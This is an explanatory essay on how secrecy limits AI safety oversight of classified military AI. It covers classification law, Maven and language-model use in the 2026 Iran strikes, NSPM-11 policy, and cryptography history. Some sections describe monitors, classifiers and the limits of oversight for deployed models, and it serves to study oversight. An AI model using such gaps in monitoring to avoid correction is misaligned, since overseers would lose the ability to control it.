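# AI safety research and classified military AI: how knowledge crosses the secrecy boundary and what oversight has worked

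## What classification hides from safety researchers

AI safety researchers study how AI systems fail and what prevents or limits those failures. Much of their work is open for anyone to read, criticise and repeat. Military and intelligence agencies now run some of the most capable AI models on classified networks, where very few outsiders can see what the models do. Cryptography and nuclear science have had a similar split for decades, with some researchers publishing their work and others working in secret government programmes.

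Governments restrict classified information by law to people they have approved, because disclosure could harm national security. A secrecy boundary separates those people and their systems from everyone else. Governments enforce it with criminal penalties for disclosure, guarded rooms and separate networks.

### Levels, clearances and separate networks

Congress has legislated on some aspects of secrecy, but presidents have more often set the American rules by executive order, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three levels of classification according to the harm an official expects from a leak: damage to national security for "Confidential" information, serious damage for "Secret" information, and exceptionally grave damage for "Top Secret" information.

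Only an official with the proper authority can classify information, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage its disclosure could cause. The government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, one of which covers the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems that bear on national security. A reliable way to make a military model misjudge its input is such a vulnerability, so the grounds for classifying a safety finding about a deployed model get stronger as the finding gets more serious.

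Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, or to prevent embarrassment. They also may not classify basic science that has no clear link to national security. These limits protect university papers on AI safety fairly well, but they are less useful to outsiders trying to learn about a failed deployment, who can't read the classified documents to judge why an official classified them.

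Secrecy also spreads from one document to the next. Anyone who summarises classified material must carry its marking over to the summary, so a test report that quotes secret intelligence becomes secret too. Officials may also classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something that the separate items do not. For example, fifty individually harmless bug reports might together show an adversary where a system is weak. Obama's order offers a partial remedy. Where only a small part of a document is classified, officials should, if practicable, move that part into an addendum so that the rest can circulate.

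A clearance is official permission to see classified information up to a given level. The holder must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know", meaning that their work requires the particular information, so someone with a Top Secret clearance cannot see every Top Secret file. Agency heads may waive the need to know for historians, former senior policy officials, and former presidents and vice-presidents, but not for engineers or safety researchers.

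Need-to-know rules limit what one spy can steal, but they can also keep a warning from the people who need it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, applied them very strictly. Quist (2002), in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, recounts a disputed case from the project's Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where staff handled solutions of highly enriched uranium, which can start a chain reaction if too much collects in one vessel. The chemist Harold Urey told a Senate committee in 1945 that the staff learned of this danger only because a scientist from the Los Alamos laboratory happened to visit. In 1988, J. M. Googin told Quist that the staff already knew of the risk and had designed their equipment for it, that the visitor suggested a larger safety margin, and that later measurements showed the original equipment would have been safe. The danger may well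 have been smaller than Urey thought, but the larger margin still depended on a visitor from another compartment of the project.

An agency can put exceptionally sensitive work in a special access programme, which admits few people and sets extra conditions for admitting them. The Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that checks how agencies apply the classification rules, has a right of access to these programmes. But an agency head may restrict that right to the office's director and one colleague, or in extreme cases to the director alone.

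Agencies must also keep unauthorised people out of any network that handles classified information. One way is to "air-gap" the network, which means disconnecting it from outside networks. This can block remote access, model updates and data transfers, as the technology site DevX points out in *Anthropic Says Pentagon-Deployed AI Immutable*. A company that fixes a fault in the public version of its model cannot assume that the fix has reached the classified copy.

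### Born secret, and the secrets of companies

One class of information needs no official's decision to become secret. The Atomic Energy Act created a category called Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page gives its scope: all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as enriched uranium, and on the use of that material to produce energy, except for whatever the government has declassified. (Declassification is an official decision that information need no longer be secret.)

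Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified" because the restriction applies from the moment anyone creates it, whether or not that person works for the government. Quist points out that someone without a clearance could write down Restricted Data of their own devising and then have no right to possess it. Regulations from 1998 soften this a little. The Secretary of Energy or the deputy must now decide personally, and in writing, that privately generated information is Restricted Data. The first such decision, in 2001, concerned a laser method of separating isotopes.

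Quist describes the idea as unique to nuclear information. AI research falls under the ordinary classification rules, so a university paper on a new way that models deceive their users stays open unless the government owns or controls the work. But under the Act's wording, a researcher who tests whether a model can help design a nuclear bomb might create Restricted Data just by getting a good answer.

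AI developers commonly withhold their training data, many of their test results and their models' weights, which are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. They do this to protect their business, and they can publish the information whenever they like. They cannot choose to publish information the state has classified, even when it concerns their own product. A classified deployment usually involves both kinds of secrecy, so the agency has not seen how the company trained the model and the company has not seen what the agency does with it.

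### What a safety researcher needs to see

These systems are mostly large language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text to produce language and, with software tools, to carry out tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations its training did not cover.

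Developers cannot guarantee alignment. Language models can depart from the goals of the people who trained them, and the risk rises when a model acts with little or no human supervision. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, lists these points as undisputed in a lawsuit between the AI company Anthropic and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense).

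Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on narrower data to change how it behaves. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves.

The US government wants much the same properties in its AI as safety researchers do, but uses other names for them. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs national security agencies to ensure their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines "steerability" as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, which is close to alignment, and "controllability" as the ability to monitor and correct a system. It also orders a classified annex and standard test methods "at appropriate classification levels", so some of those methods may be secret too.

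To judge whether a deployed system is safe, a researcher needs six kinds of information:

- The model version. In 2025 Claude, Anthropic's model, refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the commercial version, and not Claude Gov, which Anthropic makes for national security users. Test results for one version can mislead people who run the other.
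- The changes to it, whether by fine-tuning, by standing instructions or by adding and removing safeguards. Commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect what Anthropic considers harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a monitor that records risk scores for prompts and cannot intervene.
- The task. An evaluation is evidence about the task it covers and weaker evidence about any other. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) contains the company's admission that it had never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans.
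- The tools and permissions. The same wrong answer does more harm from a model that can send orders or delete files than from one that can only display text.
- The human checks. It matters who reads the output, how long they have, and whether they can overrule it.
- The record of failures, together with the number of attempts. Ten errors in a hundred tasks and ten errors in a million call for different responses.

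### A model that ranks intelligence reports

An invented case shows how classification divides these items up. An intelligence agency receives 10,000 reports a day and has enough analysts to read 200 closely. It buys a frontier model, and its own engineers fine-tune the model on five years of old reports, each with the importance score an analyst gave it. The model ranks each day's reports. It can search the agency's archive and merge duplicates, but it cannot delete anything or send anything out. Analysts read the top 200 and, as a check, another 50 drawn at random from the remaining 9,800.

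One overseas office writes its reports in an old template. Its reports in the training data were nearly all routine, so fine-tuning taught the model to give low scores to anything in that template. Then the office starts to report on something important. Every day, about 20 of its reports belong in the top 200, but the model ranks them thousands of places lower. Analysts don't complain because they haven't read them. The random check gives each of these reports about one chance in 200 of reaching an analyst, so on nine days out of ten it picks up none of the 20.

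Four parties might notice. The operator is the part of the agency that runs the system. The supplier is the company that sold the model, which in this case has no staff inside the agency. A cleared reviewer is an expert from outside the programme whom the agency gives access to classified information in order to assess the programme. The fourth party is the public, which includes nearly all safety researchers.

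| | Public | Supplier | Cleared reviewer | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Perhaps the supplier's name | The version it delivered | Yes | Yes, but not how the supplier trained it |
| Changes | No | Its own, not the agency's fine-tuning | Yes, if the access covers them | Its own, and what the supplier discloses |
| Task | At most a broad category | What the contract describes | Yes | Yes |
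| Tools and permissions | No | Only what the agency shares | Yes | Yes |
| Human checks | General policy at most | Only what the agency shares | Yes, and can interview analysts | Yes |
| Record of failures | Only after a leak or declassification | Only what the agency reports | Yes, and can look for more | Only the failures that someone noticed |

The supplier's column closely matches Anthropic's actual position. The U.S. District Court recorded that Anthropic has no direct visibility into how the Department of War uses Claude and cannot see the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitor produces. Anthropic had told an appeals court the same in April, adding that it had no "kill switch" and that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them, according to Axios's *Anthropic* (2026). A supplier that learned of the fault could not quietly fix the ranking model either, because NSPM-11 directs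 agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

Other contracts let the supplier see more. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud deployment in which OpenAI runs its own safety software, including classifiers (programs that flag forbidden uses), and involves engineers and alignment researchers with security clearances. OpenAI first published this account a day after the deal, so it is better evidence of what the company planned than of what its staff have since been able to see. The arrangement would also be of limited help here, because the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. In addition, a classifier that detects domestic surveillance or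 autonomous weapons is not designed to flag a badly ranked report.

The cleared reviewer is in the best position to find the fault, and could do so with a simple test. The reviewer would take 500 old reports now known to be important, copy each into the overseas office's template without changing a word of the content, and have the model rank both versions. If the copies rank lower, the template is the cause. The operator could run the same test right away, but may have no reason to suspect the template.

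Open research could supply that reason through a proxy test, an unclassified test built to resemble a classified task. A university group might fine-tune a public model on old news reports, where nearly all the reports from one bureau have low scores, then check whether the model gives low scores to that bureau's important stories. If it does, the group has shown that the fault can occur and can try out remedies, but it still doesn't know whether the agency's model has the fault or whether a remedy would work with the agency's data and fine-tuning.

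AI behind the secrecy boundary raises three questions. The first is how far open research of this kind can be trusted for systems that its authors will never see. The second is how knowledge crosses the boundary, since the university group has to reach an operator it cannot identify, and others can learn from the agency's failures only if those failures come out in some form. The third is which kinds of oversight work, and who in practice can make an agency run the template test and act on the result.

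## What is publicly known about AI in classified military work

American officials have said how many people use the military's AI systems, which companies supply the models, and how many targets the military struck with the help of AI. They have published almost nothing about how often the systems are wrong.

The public record contains three kinds of evidence. The first is official government statements, such as press releases and memoranda. The second is what named officials have said at conferences, to reporters or in court. The third is journalism based on unnamed sources, and readers cannot check what those sources were in a position to see.

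### What Maven does, and what the language model adds

The best-documented system is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a programme that began in 2017 and used AI to search drone video. The fullest public account is CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It draws on official demonstrations, a recent book by the journalist Katrina Manson and unpublished Palantir documents, so part of it is the seller's own description. In a strike, the system works roughly like this:

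1. Maven collects data. At Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 sources in 2024. Such sources can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents.
2. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, put a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts are supposed to check the labels.
3. The software shows the detections on one map, together with the positions of friendly forces.
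4. An operator selects a target. An algorithm then ranks the aircraft or weapons that could hit it, using measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel.
5. The operator orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

None of these steps needs a language model. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks, through software that lets users question Maven in ordinary English. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action. A Pentagon spokesperson said the models can also summarise large collections of intelligence reports. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that with Claude added, commanders could ask for a list of one type of target, such as radar stations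 or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance.

Accounts differ on whether the language model recommends targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) follows Shashank Joshi of The Economist in describing Claude as an interface that coordinates Maven's other parts and does not itself recommend targets. According to The Decoder, The Washington Post reported that the system as a whole suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, with coordinates and priorities. These accounts could both be true if other models and databases supply the candidates and Claude turns a commander's request into a list. Even then, Claude would change what the commander sees if it left out or misdescribed a candidate, much as the ranking model in the invented example changed what analysts read.

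The software is also part of a longer human process, according to Joshi's account in Defense One. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a "no-strike" list of places such as schools. A specialist matches targets to munitions, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, which operations staff use to write orders for the units. Maven shortens several of these stages. Defense One reported in March 2026 that Pentagon policy still required humans to select every target. That rule does not set how long they must spend on each one.

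### The Iran figures

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, in a campaign the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury. The public figures come from a White House count, a Washington Post report that The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) retells, and Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Stanley gave one number in a speech covered by Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* and another in a sworn court statement quoted in Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*.

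| Figure | Period | Where it comes from | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 targets struck | First 24 hours | Washington Post, via The News | Press report with unnamed sources |
| Over 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets | 96 hours | Stanley's court statement, via Arab News | Named testimony, under oath |
| More than 13,000 targets struck | 38 days | White House, via Klare | Official statement |
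| 13,000 targets, with Maven in use | 38 days | Stanley's speech, via Breaking Defense | Named testimony |

Many accounts report the last figure as 13,000 strikes, but Stanley and the White House counted targets, and one target can take several strikes. A speaker on the Council on Foreign Relations panel *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran* said AI had assisted all 13,000. Stanley said the campaign used Maven, but that does not establish that every target passed through it.

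The first-day figure has also changed in the retelling. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to others' accounts of the Post's report, the system suggested hundreds of targets and the military struck about 1,000. The first-day total was also far above the 38-day average of about 340 targets a day, so planners had probably prepared many of the early targets before the war.

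It is also unclear which language model did the work. Early press reports credit Claude. The Decoder's *DOJ invokes national security to defend xAI's unpermitted gas turbines* reports that Stanley's court statement praised "the Grok Gov Model", a version of xAI's Grok, and listed it among just four AI models supporting critical operations, including the Iran strikes, on Secret and Top Secret networks. The Justice Department filed that statement to defend xAI's power supply against a pollution lawsuit, so the government had a reason to stress Grok's importance. Commanders may have used both models. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that by September all Maven work had moved off Claude "months ago", as had about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work overall, according to Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic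 by October*.

Other published numbers measure activity. Classified use of Maven rose 89% month to month during the campaign, and daily use peaked at about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what this use produced in Iran. An unnamed official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven performed as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without making it less rigorous, but the evidence it gives covers only speed and staffing.

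In the one deadly error that has become public, an American missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab on the first day of the war and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, and American intelligence had not recorded the change. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Defense One argues that Maven let the military choose targets faster than people could verify them, which is plausible but hard to establish from one case. Klare calls AI's role unclear. An investigator could settle the matter by checking the system's logs for what put the school on the list, who checked the entry and how long the check took.

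### Eight suppliers and four models

On 1 May 2026 the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals with SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The deals cover networks at Impact Level 6, for information classified as Secret, and Impact Level 7, a partly informal label for networks with the most sensitive material (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). Anthropic is not included because of a dispute over limits on how the military may use Claude.

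This change was more gradual than the rise from one authorised supplier to eight that Kane and Chaudhry describe. xAI and OpenAI had already reached agreements in February, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) noted in a July letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Several of the eight mainly supply chips or cloud computing, and Reflection had not publicly released a model. Some companies were still settling their contracts when the Pentagon made the announcement, which gave no start dates or prices. Stanley's sworn count of four models, from June, is therefore a better guide to what was running than the list of eight companies.

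Officials have described a widening range of uses. Stanley said in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) that Maven now covers logistics, supply and budget data as well as targeting, and has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. In October the Pentagon began a trial in which AI helps manage classification, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). If such a tool classified too much, outsiders would have even less to study.

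### From reading secrets to training on them

A model can use classified documents without being trained on them. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a protected library for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model to use in its answer. The documents stay in the library, as Fortune (2026) explains, and the model's weights do not change. The operator can delete a document, and a tester can see which passages the model received.

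Training is different because the data changes the model's weights. MIT Technology Review, citing an unnamed defence official, reported that the Pentagon is planning secure facilities where companies would train military versions of their models on classified data. That data could include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would need clearances to see it, according to The Decoder. Officials wanted to try the method on unclassified data first. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* relies on the MIT Technology Review report, so it adds no independent confirmation.

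There is on-the-record evidence for part of the plan. Stanley said in September that the Pentagon would adopt commercial models and customise them with its own data, though Defense One did not specify in its account that the data would be classified.

Training models on secret data would be a large change for safety researchers. A classified system that only retrieves documents can use the same weights as a public model, so outsiders can still learn something about it from public tests of that model. Once an agency has trained the model further on secret data, outsiders cannot get the changed weights or rebuild them. The new model might also repeat secrets from its training, so the agency has a good reason to keep the model and its detailed test results classified.

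### GenAI.mil is a different system

Many of the Pentagon's highest usage figures come from GenAI.mil, a secure but unclassified platform that opened in December 2025. Officials reported over 1.3 million users by May 2026. The platform had almost 1.7 million by July, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). It offers Google's Gemini and, since late summer, models from OpenAI and xAI.

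These are counts of people who have used the platform. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that in June fewer than half of the department's employees were using AI, and that it was still unclear whether the work was any good. The Department of War says that its personnel have deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, AI programs that carry out tasks with some independence, but one official complained anonymously to Vincent in September of being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil at all. Reporters can ask the platform's users about such problems, which is much harder to do with classified systems. Success with office work on GenAI.mil is also weak evidence of how well AI performs in targeting.

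### The rules from 2024 to 2026

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024. Its full title, as given in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, covers both the use of AI for national security and AI's "Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness". A companion framework contained most of the detailed requirements. It banned some uses, such as removing humans from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For "high-impact" uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and monitor it after deployment. They also had to keep an inventory of these uses, and their chief AI officers could grant waivers. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* that tests of frontier models went through a civilian body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology,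 and that companies took part voluntarily.

The Department of War (2026) issued its AI Acceleration Strategy in a 9 January memo from Hegseth, while NSM-25 was still formally in force. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and may waive any requirement that slows AI delivery unless a statute imposes it. "We are blowing up these barriers," Hegseth said in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He counted among them testing and the "authority to operate", an approval that a system needs before it may run on a military network.

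Kane and Chaudhry write that the strategy also called for the military to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release. They argue that a month is too short to learn how a general-purpose model fails, and that soldiers will stop using systems they have learned not to trust. The accounts of the board describe what it may waive, but not which safety tests, if any, it has waived.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, which rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The new memorandum directs agencies to adopt commercial AI quickly and to ensure it is reliable, robust, steerable (a property close to alignment) and controllable. Robustness includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions, where alignment is hardest to guarantee. But the White House set no measure or pass mark for any of these terms, so two agencies could both call a model steerable after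 very different tests.

The memorandum forbids using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. Unlike the 2024 framework, it doesn't list high-impact uses or set minimum practices. Instead, it gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the Office of Management and Budget 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to write a new governance policy. The classified annex was due the same day. Some of the detailed limits may be in that annex, where the public cannot read them.

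*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) describes the memo as a sweeping revision of Biden's safeguards. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change, because both presidents held human commanders responsible for how their forces use AI. Each view fits part of the memo, since commanders are still responsible but the public version gives them far fewer specific duties.

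The memorandum assigns the National Security Agency and others to write standard test methods, so Kane and Chaudhry slightly overstate their case when they object that it named no office to carry out this assurance work and provided no money for it. The memorandum also calls only for access "without delay" and sets no 30-day deadline, although they link the 30-day rule to NSPM-11.

### The missing update on autonomous weapons

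NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon the same 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its main policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. No updated version had appeared publicly by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The latest public version is still the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

That text requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. An unnamed defence official made a stronger claim in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". A week after NSPM-11, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that he was concerned a rushed update could shorten testing or weaken human judgment.

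The directive's definitions also matter for systems like Maven. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software should count as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the present definitions instead. If the update covered targeting software, the directive's rules on testing and review could apply long before anyone fires a weapon.

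The Pentagon is also building an Autonomous Warfare Command to use such weapons. An internal memo of 30 November says the command should begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### Britain, China and other states

Britain has published more about its principles than about its classified systems. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, Britain's defence ministry requires "appropriate human oversight" of military AI under a 2024 policy called JSP 936. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In September 2025, forty-two states, not including Australia, went further and called for "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons.

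British ministers promised in 2025 to spend more than £1 billion on a "Digital Targeting Web" linking sensors to weapons, which would give Britain some of Maven's capabilities. Some NATO allies already use Maven itself, according to CSIS. Stanley has said that the Pentagon is working on AI with Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and several other allies. If allies use the same software, a fault in it may affect all of them.

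Much of the public evidence on China consists of patents, research papers and purchasing notices. Reuters used such records in October 2025 to report that the Chinese military and its suppliers were pursuing uses of DeepSeek's language models, and that the state arms maker Norinco had shown an autonomous vehicle that ran on a DeepSeek model. A purchasing notice shows what a military unit wants, but not whether the system was delivered or works. Russia and Ukraine use AI in drones. Journalists have described Israel's Lavender targeting system based on interviews with unnamed intelligence officers.

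### What remains unknown

Warren's July letter shows how little the Pentagon had told even a senator on the Armed Services Committee. She asked for the terms of the eight suppliers' contracts, the process for checking AI-generated targeting information, and the tests that compare the accuracy of different companies' models. Stanley has said that the Pentagon tests its algorithms diligently, but gave no results.

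An older figure suggests why such results matter. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in one Army corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven managed about 60%, and less than 30% in snow. Those numbers concern an early computer-vision system and say nothing about today's models. Several facts that a safety researcher would need are still missing from the public record:

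- the current error rates of Maven's detections, and of the summaries and target lists that its language models produce
- how many of the targets that Maven suggested in Iran were wrong, how many people rejected, and how long they spent on each
- how many incidents, including near misses, the military has traced to AI on classified networks
- which model versions ran during the campaign, and which tests they had passed
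- whether any company has begun to train a model on classified data
- what the classified annex to NSPM-11 permits or forbids

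## Secret discoveries in cryptography that open researchers made again

Open researchers sometimes independently discover what a secret programme already knew. If this happens quickly and often, open AI safety research will eventually find most of the faults that military and intelligence agencies keep secret, but if it is slow or rare, those faults could stay in other people's systems for years. Cryptography has two well-documented cases, with lags from a few months to about sixteen years.

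### Encryption without a shared secret

A cipher scrambles a message according to a key, which is a string of digits. Until the 1970s, the sender and the recipient both needed the same secret key, and someone had to carry it to them by a route no eavesdropper could reach. James Ellis, who worked for Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, wrote in his 1987 account *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that the armed forces had difficulty supplying enough keys in the 1960s.

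Ellis assumed, like everyone else, that secure communication required a shared secret, until he came across a wartime report from Bell Telephone Laboratories. It described a telephone line on which the recipient adds noise while the other person speaks. An eavesdropper hears only the noise, but the recipient knows exactly what the noise was and can subtract it. The two people need no shared secret because the recipient takes part in the encryption.

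In January 1970, Ellis, in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, proved that the same thing was possible for digital messages. The proof uses three enormous look-up tables, and the eavesdropper may have copies of them all:

1. The recipient picks a random secret number, looks it up in the first table and sends the sender the result.
2. The sender looks up that result together with the message in the second table, and sends back what it gives.
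3. The recipient looks up this reply together with the original secret number in the third table, which gives the message.

The eavesdropper sees both transmissions but can work backwards from them only by searching a table, which for a 100-bit message could take 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Nobody could build tables of that size, so Ellis had proved that a solution existed but had not found a practical one.

Clifford Cocks, a GCHQ mathematician, found a usable one almost four years later. His method, described in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973), relies on the fact that multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from their product is very hard. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published essentially the same method in April 1977, now called RSA after their initials.

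Small numbers are enough to show how RSA works. The recipient picks the primes 3 and 11, multiplies them to get 33, and publishes 33 along with the exponent 3. To find the secret exponent, the recipient subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results, which gives 2 × 10 = 20. The secret exponent is 7 because 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20.

To send the message 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, 31. The recipient computes 31⁷ = 27,512,614,111 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. An eavesdropper who knows 33, 3 and 31 still needs the 7, and can find it by splitting 33 into its primes. This is easy for 33, but nobody has a practical way to do it for the numbers of 600 or more digits in use today. Cocks's version differs mainly in using the product of the primes, here 33, as the public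 exponent.

Malcolm Williamson, another GCHQ mathematician, proposed a second approach in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974) and later simplified it into what cryptographers now call key exchange. Two people both know a base, say 2, and a modulus, say 11. The first secretly picks 3 and sends 2³ = 8. The second secretly picks 4 and sends 5, the remainder when 2⁴ = 16 is divided by 11. The first then raises 5 to the power 3, the second raises 8 to the power 4, and each divides the result by 11. Both get a remainder of 4, which they can use as a key without ever having sent it.

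Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University proposed public-key cryptography at a conference in June 1976 and published the key exchange that November. They knew nothing of the British work, which GCHQ disclosed in December 1997, less than a month after Ellis died. The agency published Ellis's 1970 papers only in 2016, to accompany a speech by its director (The Aperiodical, *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*).

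### What GCHQ did not find

The secret group was first, but it had few people to consult. In August 1976, Williamson (1976) admitted in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* to having come to doubt the whole theory, because there was no proof that the method was secure. Williamson suspected a flaw in one way of speeding up the method, could not find it, and "would be grateful if anyone else can". Williamson also referred to open research on how many steps a calculation needs, but regretted lacking the background to understand it. At the end of 1977, GCHQ was still only considering possible applications.

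The open researchers also found things the secret group had missed, including the digital signature. In the RSA example, the owner of the secret exponent can sign the message 4 by raising it to the power 7 and taking the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 16. Anyone can check the signature by raising 16 to the public power 3, which gives back 4 after the same division. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, writes that signatures did not occur to the British, and neither Cocks's note nor Williamson's 1976 note describes them. Schneier also writes that the British did not see their invention as a way to manage keys. This is less convincing, because Ellis's history opens with the problem of managing keys, and in his 1970 paper he calls remote key-setting a very profitable use.

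Ralph Merkle and Hellman also published a public-key scheme in 1977 based on the "knapsack problem", the puzzle of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. Ellis acknowledged that the closed community had not anticipated the scheme, though it turned out to be weak.

### How differential cryptanalysis works

The second case concerns a way of breaking ciphers. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to encrypt the traffic of its cash machines. IBM's cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the National Bureau of Standards adopted in 1977 for unclassified government data. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, advised on the cipher.

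DES encrypts a message in 64-bit blocks under a 56-bit key. It splits each block into halves and then runs 16 rounds. In each round it mixes one half with part of the key, passes the result through eight small tables called S-boxes, rearranges the output and mixes that into the other half. Each S-box turns six bits into four. DES mixes with XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match.

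An attacker who knows a message but not the key quickly loses track of it, because unknown key bits enter every S-box in every round. Differential cryptanalysis gets round this by following the difference between two messages. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explains the method from the position of someone who helped to design the cipher:

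1. The attacker has the target machine encrypt many pairs of messages, all with the same chosen difference.
2. The key drops out of that difference. Take the inputs 010110 and 100010, which differ by 110100. XORing both with the key bits 011011 gives 001101 and 111001, which also differ by 110100. Any other key bits would leave the same difference.
3. An S-box changes the difference, but some outcomes are more likely than others. When the inputs to the first S-box differ by 110100, there are 32 possible pairs of inputs, and for eight of them the outputs differ by 0010. If all 16 possible output differences were equally common, each would come up only twice.
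4. The attacker links likely outcomes from round to round, and so predicts a difference near the end of the encryption.
5. When a pair of encrypted messages fits the prediction, the attacker tests which values of a few key bits in the last round are consistent with it. Over many pairs, the correct value comes up most often.

The probabilities multiply, so each extra round makes a prediction much less likely to hold. The best pattern against DES involves three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round. The chance that it holds in one of those rounds is 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32, or about 1 in 234. An attack on all 16 rounds requires it to hold six times, and the chance of that is about 1 in 160 trillion.

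Adi Shamir, who had helped invent RSA, and Eli Biham worked on differential cryptanalysis in Israel from 1988. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) reported that the technique broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer, and versions with up to 15 rounds in fewer steps than trying every key. It did not break the full 16-round version until Biham and Shamir improved the attack in 1992, and even then it needed about 160 trillion chosen messages.

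### Why DES withstood the attack

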